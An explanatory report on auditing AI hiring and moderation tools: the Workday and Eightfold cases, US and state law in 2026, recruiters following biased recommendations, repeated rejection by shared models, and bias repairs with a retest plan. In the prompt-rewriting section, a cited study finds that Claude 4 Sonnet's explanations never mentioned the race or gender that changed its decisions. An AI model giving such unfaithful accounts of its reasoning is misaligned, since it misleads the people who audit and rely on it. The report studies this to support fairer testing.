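Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that under the contracts, the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content. A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably access the data to send notices, because the contracts make an exception for court orders. Beeler held that the exception doesn't give Workday the kind of control that would require it to produce the data as evidence. Meanwhile, some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs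 to ask Workday.

The plaintiffs did win access to the diversity reports that Workday files as an employer, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring. These reports may show what Workday knew about disparities among its own applicants or staff, but they can't show what happened at the thousands of other companies that use the software.

### The rulings and filings of 2026

Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the California district court hearing the case took the opposite one in 2017, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin let the age claim continue. On July 6 she refused Workday an immediate appeal, saying an appeal would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still end the age claim later without examining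 the software.

On June 22 she allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) points out that the state's law could therefore protect applicants who live elsewhere. The judge dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. That ruling was procedural, so it is not evidence that the tools treat Asian Americans fairly.

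In September the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants by race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If she agrees, they would have to sue one by one. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, which the court has not yet ruled on:

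- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained so far don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Without the missing ages, the plaintiffs can't calculate a selection rate for people over 40. Lin suggested in 2025 estimating age from graduation year. But some people graduate late, and some older applicants leave the year out, so the auditor would have to check the estimates against applicants whose age is known.

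The comparison of employers is weaker than it looks because people joined the case after employers had turned them down, so their stories would be similar whether or not the software was biased. A proper test would cover all applicants, including those who were hired, and check whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger people is wider at the employers that switched the feature on. Ideally it would also compare the same employers before and after they switched it on. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

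### Kistler v. Eightfold

The job seekers suing Eightfold AI argue that its evaluations are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers credit reports and many background checks. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, presents this as a separate theory of liability from the one in the Workday case.

If the argument succeeds, an employer that planned to reject an applicant because of such a report would first have to give the applicant a copy, and the applicant could dispute mistakes in it. Several thousand reports could give an auditor enough real scores to detect bias without the vendor's cooperation, though a single report would not. The auditor would still have to account for rejected applicants being the most likely to receive and share their reports.

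### The law in December 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, the legal theory on which the Workday case depends. The EEOC has deleted its guidance on testing hiring software for adverse impact, and on April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Mills reports that a federal memo in June 2026 went further, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

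Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an order or a memo can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue on their own, as Mobley has done. But they have lost the help of an agency that could investigate employers and demand records, which matters most when evidence is hard to get.

Some states are moving the other way. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* contrasts the federal retreat with recent steps by New York and New Jersey. Connecticut now bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. The main duties that apply to hiring software start on different dates:

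| Law | Main duty for hiring | Start |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit with published results | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California civil rights rules | No discriminatory use of automated systems; keep their records for four years | October 1, 2025 |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | AI is no defence against a discrimination claim | October 1, 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Tell applicants about automated decisions and give them access to information about these | January 1, 2027 |
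| Colorado's replacement AI law | Tell people when software has influenced an important decision about them | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs and provide human oversight | December 2, 2027 |

Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their software. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law. The EU's duties for hiring systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but amendments delayed them by 16 months.

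Under California's civil rights rules, a court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recently, and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, but an employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them, which conflicts with the advice to keep them privileged.

The EU law would help with missing group data because it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive information such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. But it generally lets suppliers of hiring software assess their own compliance. Until at least late 2027, applicants in most places will depend on employers choosing to commission independent audits and publish the results.

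## Whether human review and a choice of employers limit the harm

Even if nobody audits the software that ranked Ikram, a recruiter might notice that it underrated her, or she could apply to another company. Neither protection is reliable, because people tend to follow biased recommendations and the next company's software may make the same mistake.

### Do people correct the software?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 estimate that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. To test how much that review helps, they had 528 people in the United States choose applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

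In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Two applicants were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so a participant who rejected him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers made up the AI recommendations. In the "moderate" rounds, they favoured white applicants as often as three real embedding models did, or favoured the other group at that same rate. In the "severe" rounds, they favoured only one group.

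The results for high-status jobs were:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often people chose more white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

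Without recommendations, participants favoured neither group. When the recommendations were moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted severe bias only slightly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links, for example, white people with high status. Taking the test seemed to make them about 13% more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes. The evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

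The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters follow software. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse applicant because the four main applicants were equally good. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would catch an obvious mistake.

People sometimes correct for a system's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people saw recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Participants relied on the recommendations less when they noticed the bias. A recruiter may find bias harder to notice, because a moderate preference shows only over many decisions.

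Evidence from recruiters at work is mixed. In their study of pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm led to better hires. They also cite a 2024 study of a large company by Bursell and Roumbanis, in which people's judgments were more discriminatory with algorithmic recommendations than without them. Recruiters don't always follow the order they are given. In other research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, where there were fewer applications to read, applicants from the bottom half of a ranking made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

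However, reviewers can only correct the ranking of people whose files they open. If a recruiter reads the top 20 of 400 files and Ikram is 26th, the recruiter can remove an unsuitable applicant from the list but can't add her. Participants in the experiment saw every applicant, so they had a better chance of correcting the software than this recruiter does.

Kath and colleagues write that moderators are often overwhelmed by the number of cases, and describe language models that summarise the evidence and draft explanations of decisions for them. A moderator who reads such a summary before watching Joel's video may likewise repeat the model's mistake, although this is an inference from the hiring research. Reviewers can catch errors when they examine the content themselves, as reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe did.

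Ikram's auditor can test the employer's human review by giving recruiters the same files, with the "strong match" label on Ikram's file for half the recruiters and on an equally qualified rival's for the other half. If the recruiters' choices change with the label, their review is not an independent check. The auditor should also include some files from below the cut-off, without scores, and count how many the recruiters would advance.

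### Ten employers, one score

Suppose Ikram applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 30% of applicants. If they decide independently and she has an average chance at each, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same score and the same cut-off, they all reject the same 30% of applicants, and applying to nine more employers doesn't help her.

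Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how far their decisions overlap:

homogenisation = share of people whom every employer rejects / share expected if employers decided independently

A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. For the ten employers with a shared score, the value is about 51,000.

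A high value is not necessarily unfair, because every employer hiring a lawyer should turn down someone who has not passed the bar exam. The measure also does not show whether the rejected people belong to one group. In the paper's tests on US census data, the overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that compares only group averages could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

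The 2022 paper tested whether shared components cause this overlap, using tasks such as predicting income and creditworthiness. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records. The results for shared base models were mixed. With RoBERTa, training only a new layer on top of the unchanged base model produced more overlap between groups than fine-tuning. In the image tests, failures overlapped most among models that didn't share a base model. Two hiring companies that fine-tune the same base model won't necessarily reject the same people, so an auditor has to measure the overlap.

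### When every employer chooses the more accurate tool

A shared model can also harm the employers who use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two employers who each hire one person, in random order. Each can have its own managers rank the candidates or use software available to both. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each employer does better by using the software, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

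A small example shows how. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Rankings contain random mistakes, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor: 0.50 for managers and 0.46 for the software, which is therefore slightly more accurate. The average value of each employer's hire is:

| Who uses the software | First employer | Second employer |
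|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only the first | 6.38 | 6.14 |
| Both | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each employer gains by switching to the shared ranking, but when both switch, both are worse off than before. Whoever hires second always gets the shared ranking's second choice, whereas an employer hiring second from its own ranking often gets its first choice.

The loss here is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the software's factor falls to 0.44. The theorem proves that such a loss is possible, not that it is large or common. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), using a different model of hiring, concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can be high even if the same applicants are rejected every time.

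### How often language models reject the same people

Choosing an employer that uses a different model may not help Ikram much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They compared some of the ratings with their own and treated the differences as the models' errors. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65, and more accurate models had more similar errors. The correlation is probably overstated, because a mistake in a human rating counts as the same error in every model.

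They then simulated 20 employers with the same job description, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had decided independently, the figure would have been 0.3%.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models from different companies, each before and after the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant. For 76 occupations, the models chose which of two invented candidates to interview. The researchers gave one candidate in each pair eight identities in turn, changing the name to signal race and gender and the graduation date to signal age.

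After the extra training, the share of candidates rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had independently rejected half the candidates, that share would have been about 0.1%. Much of the increase may have occurred because the extra training also made the models better at choosing the candidate whose skills and experience matched the job.

The share of candidates rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the combination of race, gender and age, and age was the main cause. Qualifications can't explain these differences, because the same candidate appeared under all eight identities. The extra training lowered older candidates' chances of an interview by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with drops in eight of the ten models.

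Both studies probably overestimate how often every employer would reject a real applicant. Kim and colleagues gave every employer the same job description, and Bone and colleagues had every model compare a candidate with the same rival, but Ikram would apply for somewhat different jobs and compete with different people each time.

### Repeated rejection in real hiring

The best evidence from a real labour market comes from pymetrics, whose software used online games to score applicants to 156 employers. Among people who made four applications, 10% received a recommendation to reject on all four. If the recommendations had been independent, about 3% would have, given the software's average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among the 522 people who made ten applications, 4%, or about 21 people, received a recommendation to reject on all ten.

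The employers mostly used different pymetrics models, but these models drew on many of the same game results. Some overlap in employers' decisions would also arise without shared software, because stronger applicants do better everywhere. To see how much, Bommasani and colleagues compared the results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently.

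That comparison may overstate the effect of the shared software. The fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so few differences in quality could lead several employers to reject the same one. Real applicants differ much more, and some of the excess rejection in the pymetrics data may come from those differences. The study had no separate measure of applicant quality.

Applying more widely did help. Pymetrics reran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied only to jobs related to their actual applications, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

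The data contain the software's recommendations but not the employers' final decisions, so the number of jobs lost can only be inferred. The data also come from games rather than résumés. Researchers have used experiments and simulations to measure repeated rejection by language models that read résumés, but repeated rejection of real applicants by these models is still a hypothesised harm.

### Is one shared model easier to correct?

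Some researchers doubt that shared models leave applicants worse off overall. Kim and colleagues summarise an argument by Peng and Garg that about as many people get jobs whether or not employers share a model, and that applicants who receive several offers gain more choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also focuses on who finally gets a job rather than who passes the first screening. This is a fair objection to treating every rejection as a lost job, but people who are repeatedly rejected can still be harmed, because a long period of unemployment can make the next interview less likely.

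A stronger argument for shared software is that it is easier to audit than hundreds of managers. Nobody could have 495 managers judge the same 939 applicants under identical conditions, as pymetrics did with its models. A vendor that finds a bias can also correct it for all its customers at once.

Managers can also be biased. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which automated résumé screening cut the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two thirds, compared with human recruiters. But bias varies between companies. The 2022 paper on repeated rejection cites evidence that 21% of companies accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a biased manager at one company therefore has a good chance of fairer treatment at another, but loses that chance if both companies use the same biased model.

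The argument also requires that someone can inspect the model and will act on the results. Bommasani and colleagues needed the vendor's agreement to get their data, and Workday's bias tests have stayed confidential. An update sent to every customer can also spread a new bias. Bone and colleagues traced the training of one model family, Olmo, and found that the stage that most improved its ability to match candidates to jobs was also the one that increased its bias against older applicants.

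## Reducing the bias and testing again

Suppose Joel's auditor finds that the platform wrongly flags 6% of harmless captions about gay parents and 2% of those about straight parents. The platform's engineers could change how they use the classifier's scores, what text they give it or how they train it. They would probably start with the scores, because that doesn't require retraining. None of these repairs is reliable, and some of them harm groups that nobody was checking.

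### Changing the threshold or adjusting the scores

Raising the threshold for every caption reduces wrongful flags but leaves up more abuse. The platform could instead raise it only for captions that mention gay people. If 2% of harmless captions about gay parents score above 0.86, a threshold of 0.86 for captions that mention gay people and 0.8 for all others gives both groups the same false positive rate. However, a hateful caption that mentions gay people would also need a score of 0.86 before the system acts, so the platform would miss more abuse of the people it meant to help.

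Baldini and colleagues tested subtler adjustments on toxicity classifiers made from 14 base models. One method, HPS, changes some of the classifier's decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to bring the groups' error rates closer together. It was very effective at closing the gap but reduced accuracy somewhat. Because the changes are random, two identical captions can get different decisions. Another method, the Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the scores before applying a threshold and lets the team choose how much accuracy to give up. At best, it halved the gap while reducing accuracy by 2%, and it runs in minutes on a laptop.

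For a BERT classifier, the Fair Score Transformer changed the equalized odds gap as follows:

| Comments that mention | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gender | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The researchers fitted the adjustment to broad categories such as gender. It halved the gap for gender but did not reduce it for comments about LGBT people, so a report on only the broad category would have left out the result that matters to Joel.

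An adjustment also depends on the threshold. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) warns that its adjusted scores do not stay fair if the threshold changes, so the team has to recalculate the adjustment for each new threshold.

Switching to a larger base model is not a reliable alternative. Baldini and colleagues tested models with 12 million to 400 million parameters, and size explained only about 13% of the variation in the gap on one dataset and 4% on the other.

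### The objection to adjusting by group

If two captions score 0.83 and the platform removes only the one about straight parents, the removed caption's author could reasonably call that discrimination. In US hiring, such an adjustment may also be illegal, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that added 0.05 to the score of every applicant of Ikram's ethnicity would risk breaking that law, even with good evidence that the software underrates them.

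The reply is that the two scores aren't equivalent. If harmless captions about gay parents score higher than equally harmless ones about straight parents, a single threshold already treats similar captions differently, and the adjustment corrects a measurement error. This argument is convincing when the auditor has measured the error against reliable labels, which is possible in moderation. It is weaker in hiring, where nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. It also doesn't settle the legal question, because the 1991 ban has no exception for scores known to be biased.

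An employer can reduce the legal risk by using group data only for testing, then fixing the software for all applicants alike. For example, it could remove a misleading input or choose a different model. The ban on adjusting employment tests doesn't cover moderation. A platform can adjust for what a caption mentions without recording which users are gay.

### Removing names and identity terms

Ikram's employer could scrub résumés, deleting names, pronouns and titles before the software reads them. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested how well scrubbing hides gender from nine embedding models, using 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles. A classifier that used the embeddings and the applicants' qualifications guessed gender correctly 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies and 75%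 to 80% of the time with scrubbed ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Other details can reveal ethnicity too. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore to résumés without names. A model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the language line alone. When 18 models compared each résumé with a version lacking these details, the gap in win rates between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6.5 percentage points, and Chinese men usually did best.

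In the Sydney experiment by Chen and Xiao, models also recognised applicants' backgrounds but scored the applicants almost equally. The Singapore researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, which may have exaggerated the effect, but deleting names still does not guarantee equal treatment.

Removing more words can reduce the bias. Baksi and colleagues searched BERT's embeddings for words close to "he" and "she" and deleted the 75 most relevant from the training biographies. The classifier's gender bias then fell for every occupation, whereas balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies had barely changed it. But a word that reveals gender may also describe a qualification, so the employer should check that the software can still identify good bookkeepers.

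In content moderation, deleting identity terms can remove what makes a post hateful, as when "I hate gay people" becomes "I hate people". Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried a milder version by setting the embeddings of such terms to zero before fine-tuning. A classifier trained on posts from the social network Gab then correctly passed 83% of harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group, up from 72%, but its F1 score for detecting hate speech fell from 0.50 to 0.44.

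### Adding balanced or counterfactual examples

If most training examples that mention gay people are abusive, developers can add harmless ones, though simply balancing the numbers did little in the experiments by Steed and colleagues. Adding more data of all kinds may help. Baldini and colleagues found that on the larger of their two datasets, the gap between groups generally kept shrinking as they added fine-tuning examples, even after accuracy stopped improving. On the smaller one, the gap went up and down.

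A team can also write counterfactual examples, in which a small change to an existing text reverses its label. For instance, "Women are terrible drivers" is sexist, but "Beginners are terrible drivers" is not. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, compared BERT classifiers trained with and without such examples:

| Test | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Harmful texts missed |
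|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, real posts with identity terms | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism, real posts with gendered words | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

On real posts, the classifiers missed far less abuse but flagged more harmless texts. The drivers example suggests why. Its two sentences differ only in "women", so the classifier may learn that the word itself is a sign of sexism. Both types of error fell on HateCheck. Most of the hate speech examples changed an emotional word rather than an identity term, which may have taught the classifier to accept sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". So mixing several kinds of change seems safer than changing only the identity terms.

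Joel's platform could also add pairs of sentences that share a label, such as "My husband burned dinner again" and "My wife burned dinner again", both marked "allowed". These would train the classifier directly to give the same label when "husband" is swapped for "wife".

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to stop a model from using information about a group even when the text contains it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a common version called gradient reversal, which works like this:

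1. The shared part of the network, the encoder, turns an applicant's profile into a list of numbers.
2. One output layer uses the list to predict a suitability score, and another uses it to guess the applicant's gender.
3. The program measures both errors. For each parameter, it calculates how a small increase would change each error. This rate of change is the gradient.
4. It updates the gender guesser in the usual way, so the guesser gets better.
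5. It reverses the sign of the gender gradient before passing it back to the encoder. The encoder therefore changes in a way that makes gender harder to guess, while still learning to predict the score.

For each encoder parameter, the update is:

new value = old value − step size × (score gradient − λ × gender gradient)

Here λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the gender guesser. Suppose a parameter's score gradient is 0.2 and its gender gradient is −0.5, so raising it would make scoring slightly worse and guessing gender easier. With λ = 1, ordinary training on both tasks would add the gradients to get −0.3 and raise the parameter. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the gender gradient, which gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the program lowers the parameter.

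The researchers trained the software on scores that were deliberately biased by gender, as real hiring records may be. Because the data are synthetic, they also had unbiased scores and could check how many of the 100 best candidates the software put in its own top 100. These are the averages of the results for the nine embedding models:

| Text and training | Ratio of women to men in the top 100 | Best candidates found | Gap between men and women found |
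|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 0.28 | 67% | 54 points |
| Original, adversarial | 0.55 | 76% | 31 points |
| Scrubbed, ordinary | 0.75 | 74% | 16 points |
| Scrubbed, adversarial | 0.76 | 78% | 19 points |

Scrubbing made the results fairer than adversarial training did. Combining the two found more of the best candidates than scrubbing alone, but it narrowed the gap between men and women for only five of the nine models and widened it for the other four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend using adversarial training with scrubbing, not instead of it, but the combination still needs testing with the employer's own model.

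Adversarial training can also remove information needed for the task. In *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022), it cut a classifier's accuracy at predicting occupations from 81% to 36%. The paper's own method penalises the classifier for relying on words that reveal gender, but lets it use them where necessary. This method reduced the gender gap about as much as adversarial training did and kept accuracy at 80%.

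If a classifier fails to guess gender from the encoder's output, the information may still be there, because the classifier may just be weak. Once the encoder is trained, the auditor should train a new gender classifier on its output, then check the software's decisions.

### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning

Reducing bias in the base model would be convenient because every classifier made from it could benefit. Steed and colleagues found that doing this hardly changed the bias of the finished classifier, but Jin and colleagues found that some of the benefit carried over.

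Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias. For hate speech, they added a penalty whenever removing an identity term changed the model's output:

total error = classification error + α × sum of (change in output when the term is removed)²

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then replaced the classification layer with a new one and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without the penalty.

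The table shows the total difference between the false positive rates for individual identity terms and the overall rate, so lower is better. The datasets were posts from Gab and from a white supremacist forum, and each served as the first task for the other.

| Final dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Earlier task without penalty | Earlier task with penalty | Penalty on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
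| Gab posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Forum posts | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on an earlier task, with or without the penalty. The penalty's extra benefit was small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence is clearer where both rounds used halves of the Gab collection, and the penalty reduced the total from 17.7 to 10.0. Applying the penalty to the final task worked much better, but it lowered the F1 score on Gab posts from 0.50 to 0.43, while applying it to the earlier task did not lower the score.

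Jin and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues because the two groups intervened differently. Steed's group added noise to the embeddings or subtracted a gender direction from them, and neither change taught the model to do a task fairly. Subtracting a direction can also leave much of the bias in place. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, cite earlier work in which words with similar biases still clustered together after the subtraction. Jin's group retrained the whole model on labelled examples, often for a task close to the final one. They also found that the repaired model's reliance on identity terms was less likely to change at the start of the second round.

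The benefit was less reliable when the tasks differed more. A model repaired on occupation prediction and then fine-tuned to match pronouns to people had a larger gender gap (9.3 points) than one fine-tuned without the repair (8.0 points). Trying to repair several biases at once also gave unstable results. Jin and colleagues advise testing the final classifier even when its base model has been repaired.

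### Rewriting the prompt

A team using a prompted model can add an instruction such as "do not let race or gender influence this decision". Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that four such instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. But the bias returned when the prompt also included a company's name and location and a description of its culture. In one version of Mistral, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

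Newer models already tend to favour Black-associated and female names slightly, so a team that assumes the opposite bias could widen the gap. The auditor should measure the direction of the bias before anyone edits the prompt.

Asking the model to explain its decision did not reliably reduce bias. In one test by Karvonen and Marks, explanations made the bias disappear, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model.

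Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while reading a text. They found the direction in which these differed between groups, then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

new activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint. The method kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a hosted model would have to ask its supplier to apply it.

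### Withdrawing the system

If the repairs fail, the company can stop using the software. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys give the example of a recruitment model that Amazon discontinued. The model had learned from hiring data dominated by men and penalised résumés containing terms associated with women.

A company should withdraw the software if it still disadvantages a group after repair, or if it cannot distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants. Withdrawal does not guarantee fairer decisions, because managers and moderators can be biased too, so the company should also test whatever replaces the software. A platform could withdraw only part of a system, such as automatic removal, and have moderators decide whether to take a post down. They should judge the post before they see the classifier's score, since reviewers tend to follow biased recommendations.

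Turning the software off does not undo its earlier decisions. Joel's platform should recheck the captions it removed and cancel any wrongful strikes. Ikram's employer should have someone read the applications the software ranked too low, at least for jobs that are still open.

### A retest plan

A repaired system needs a new test, preferably by someone who did not work on the repair.

1. **Set the target first.** Before seeing the results, the team should decide how small the gap must become and how much additional missed abuse or lost accuracy it will accept.
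2. **Use fresh texts.** The engineers may have fitted the repair to the original test texts, so the auditor should keep a separate set that they never see. To confirm a fall in wrongful flags from 6% to 2%, the earlier sample-size formula gives 16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.04², or about 380 harmless captions for each version.
3. **Measure both kinds of error.** A repair can reduce one and increase the other, as the counterfactual examples did on real posts.
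4. **Include groups that the repair did not target.** Chand and colleagues tried 160 targeted repairs on ten language models. Only 20.6% significantly improved a combined score for fairness and coherence on the intended kind of bias, while 31.5% of the checks on other kinds found a significant decline. They tested stereotypes in short texts, not moderation or hiring decisions, but the risk is serious enough to justify retesting every group in the original audit, including combinations such as Black gay parents.
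5. **Test the whole product.** The test should include the real prompt, company description, threshold and human review, because a repair that works in a simple test can fail once these are added.
6. **Repeat the test after every update.** A new model version, prompt, threshold or training run can bring the bias back. If the supplier does not announce updates, the auditor can send the same sample every month and run the full test again when the scores change. The company should keep the last version that passed, so that it can switch back if the new one fails.
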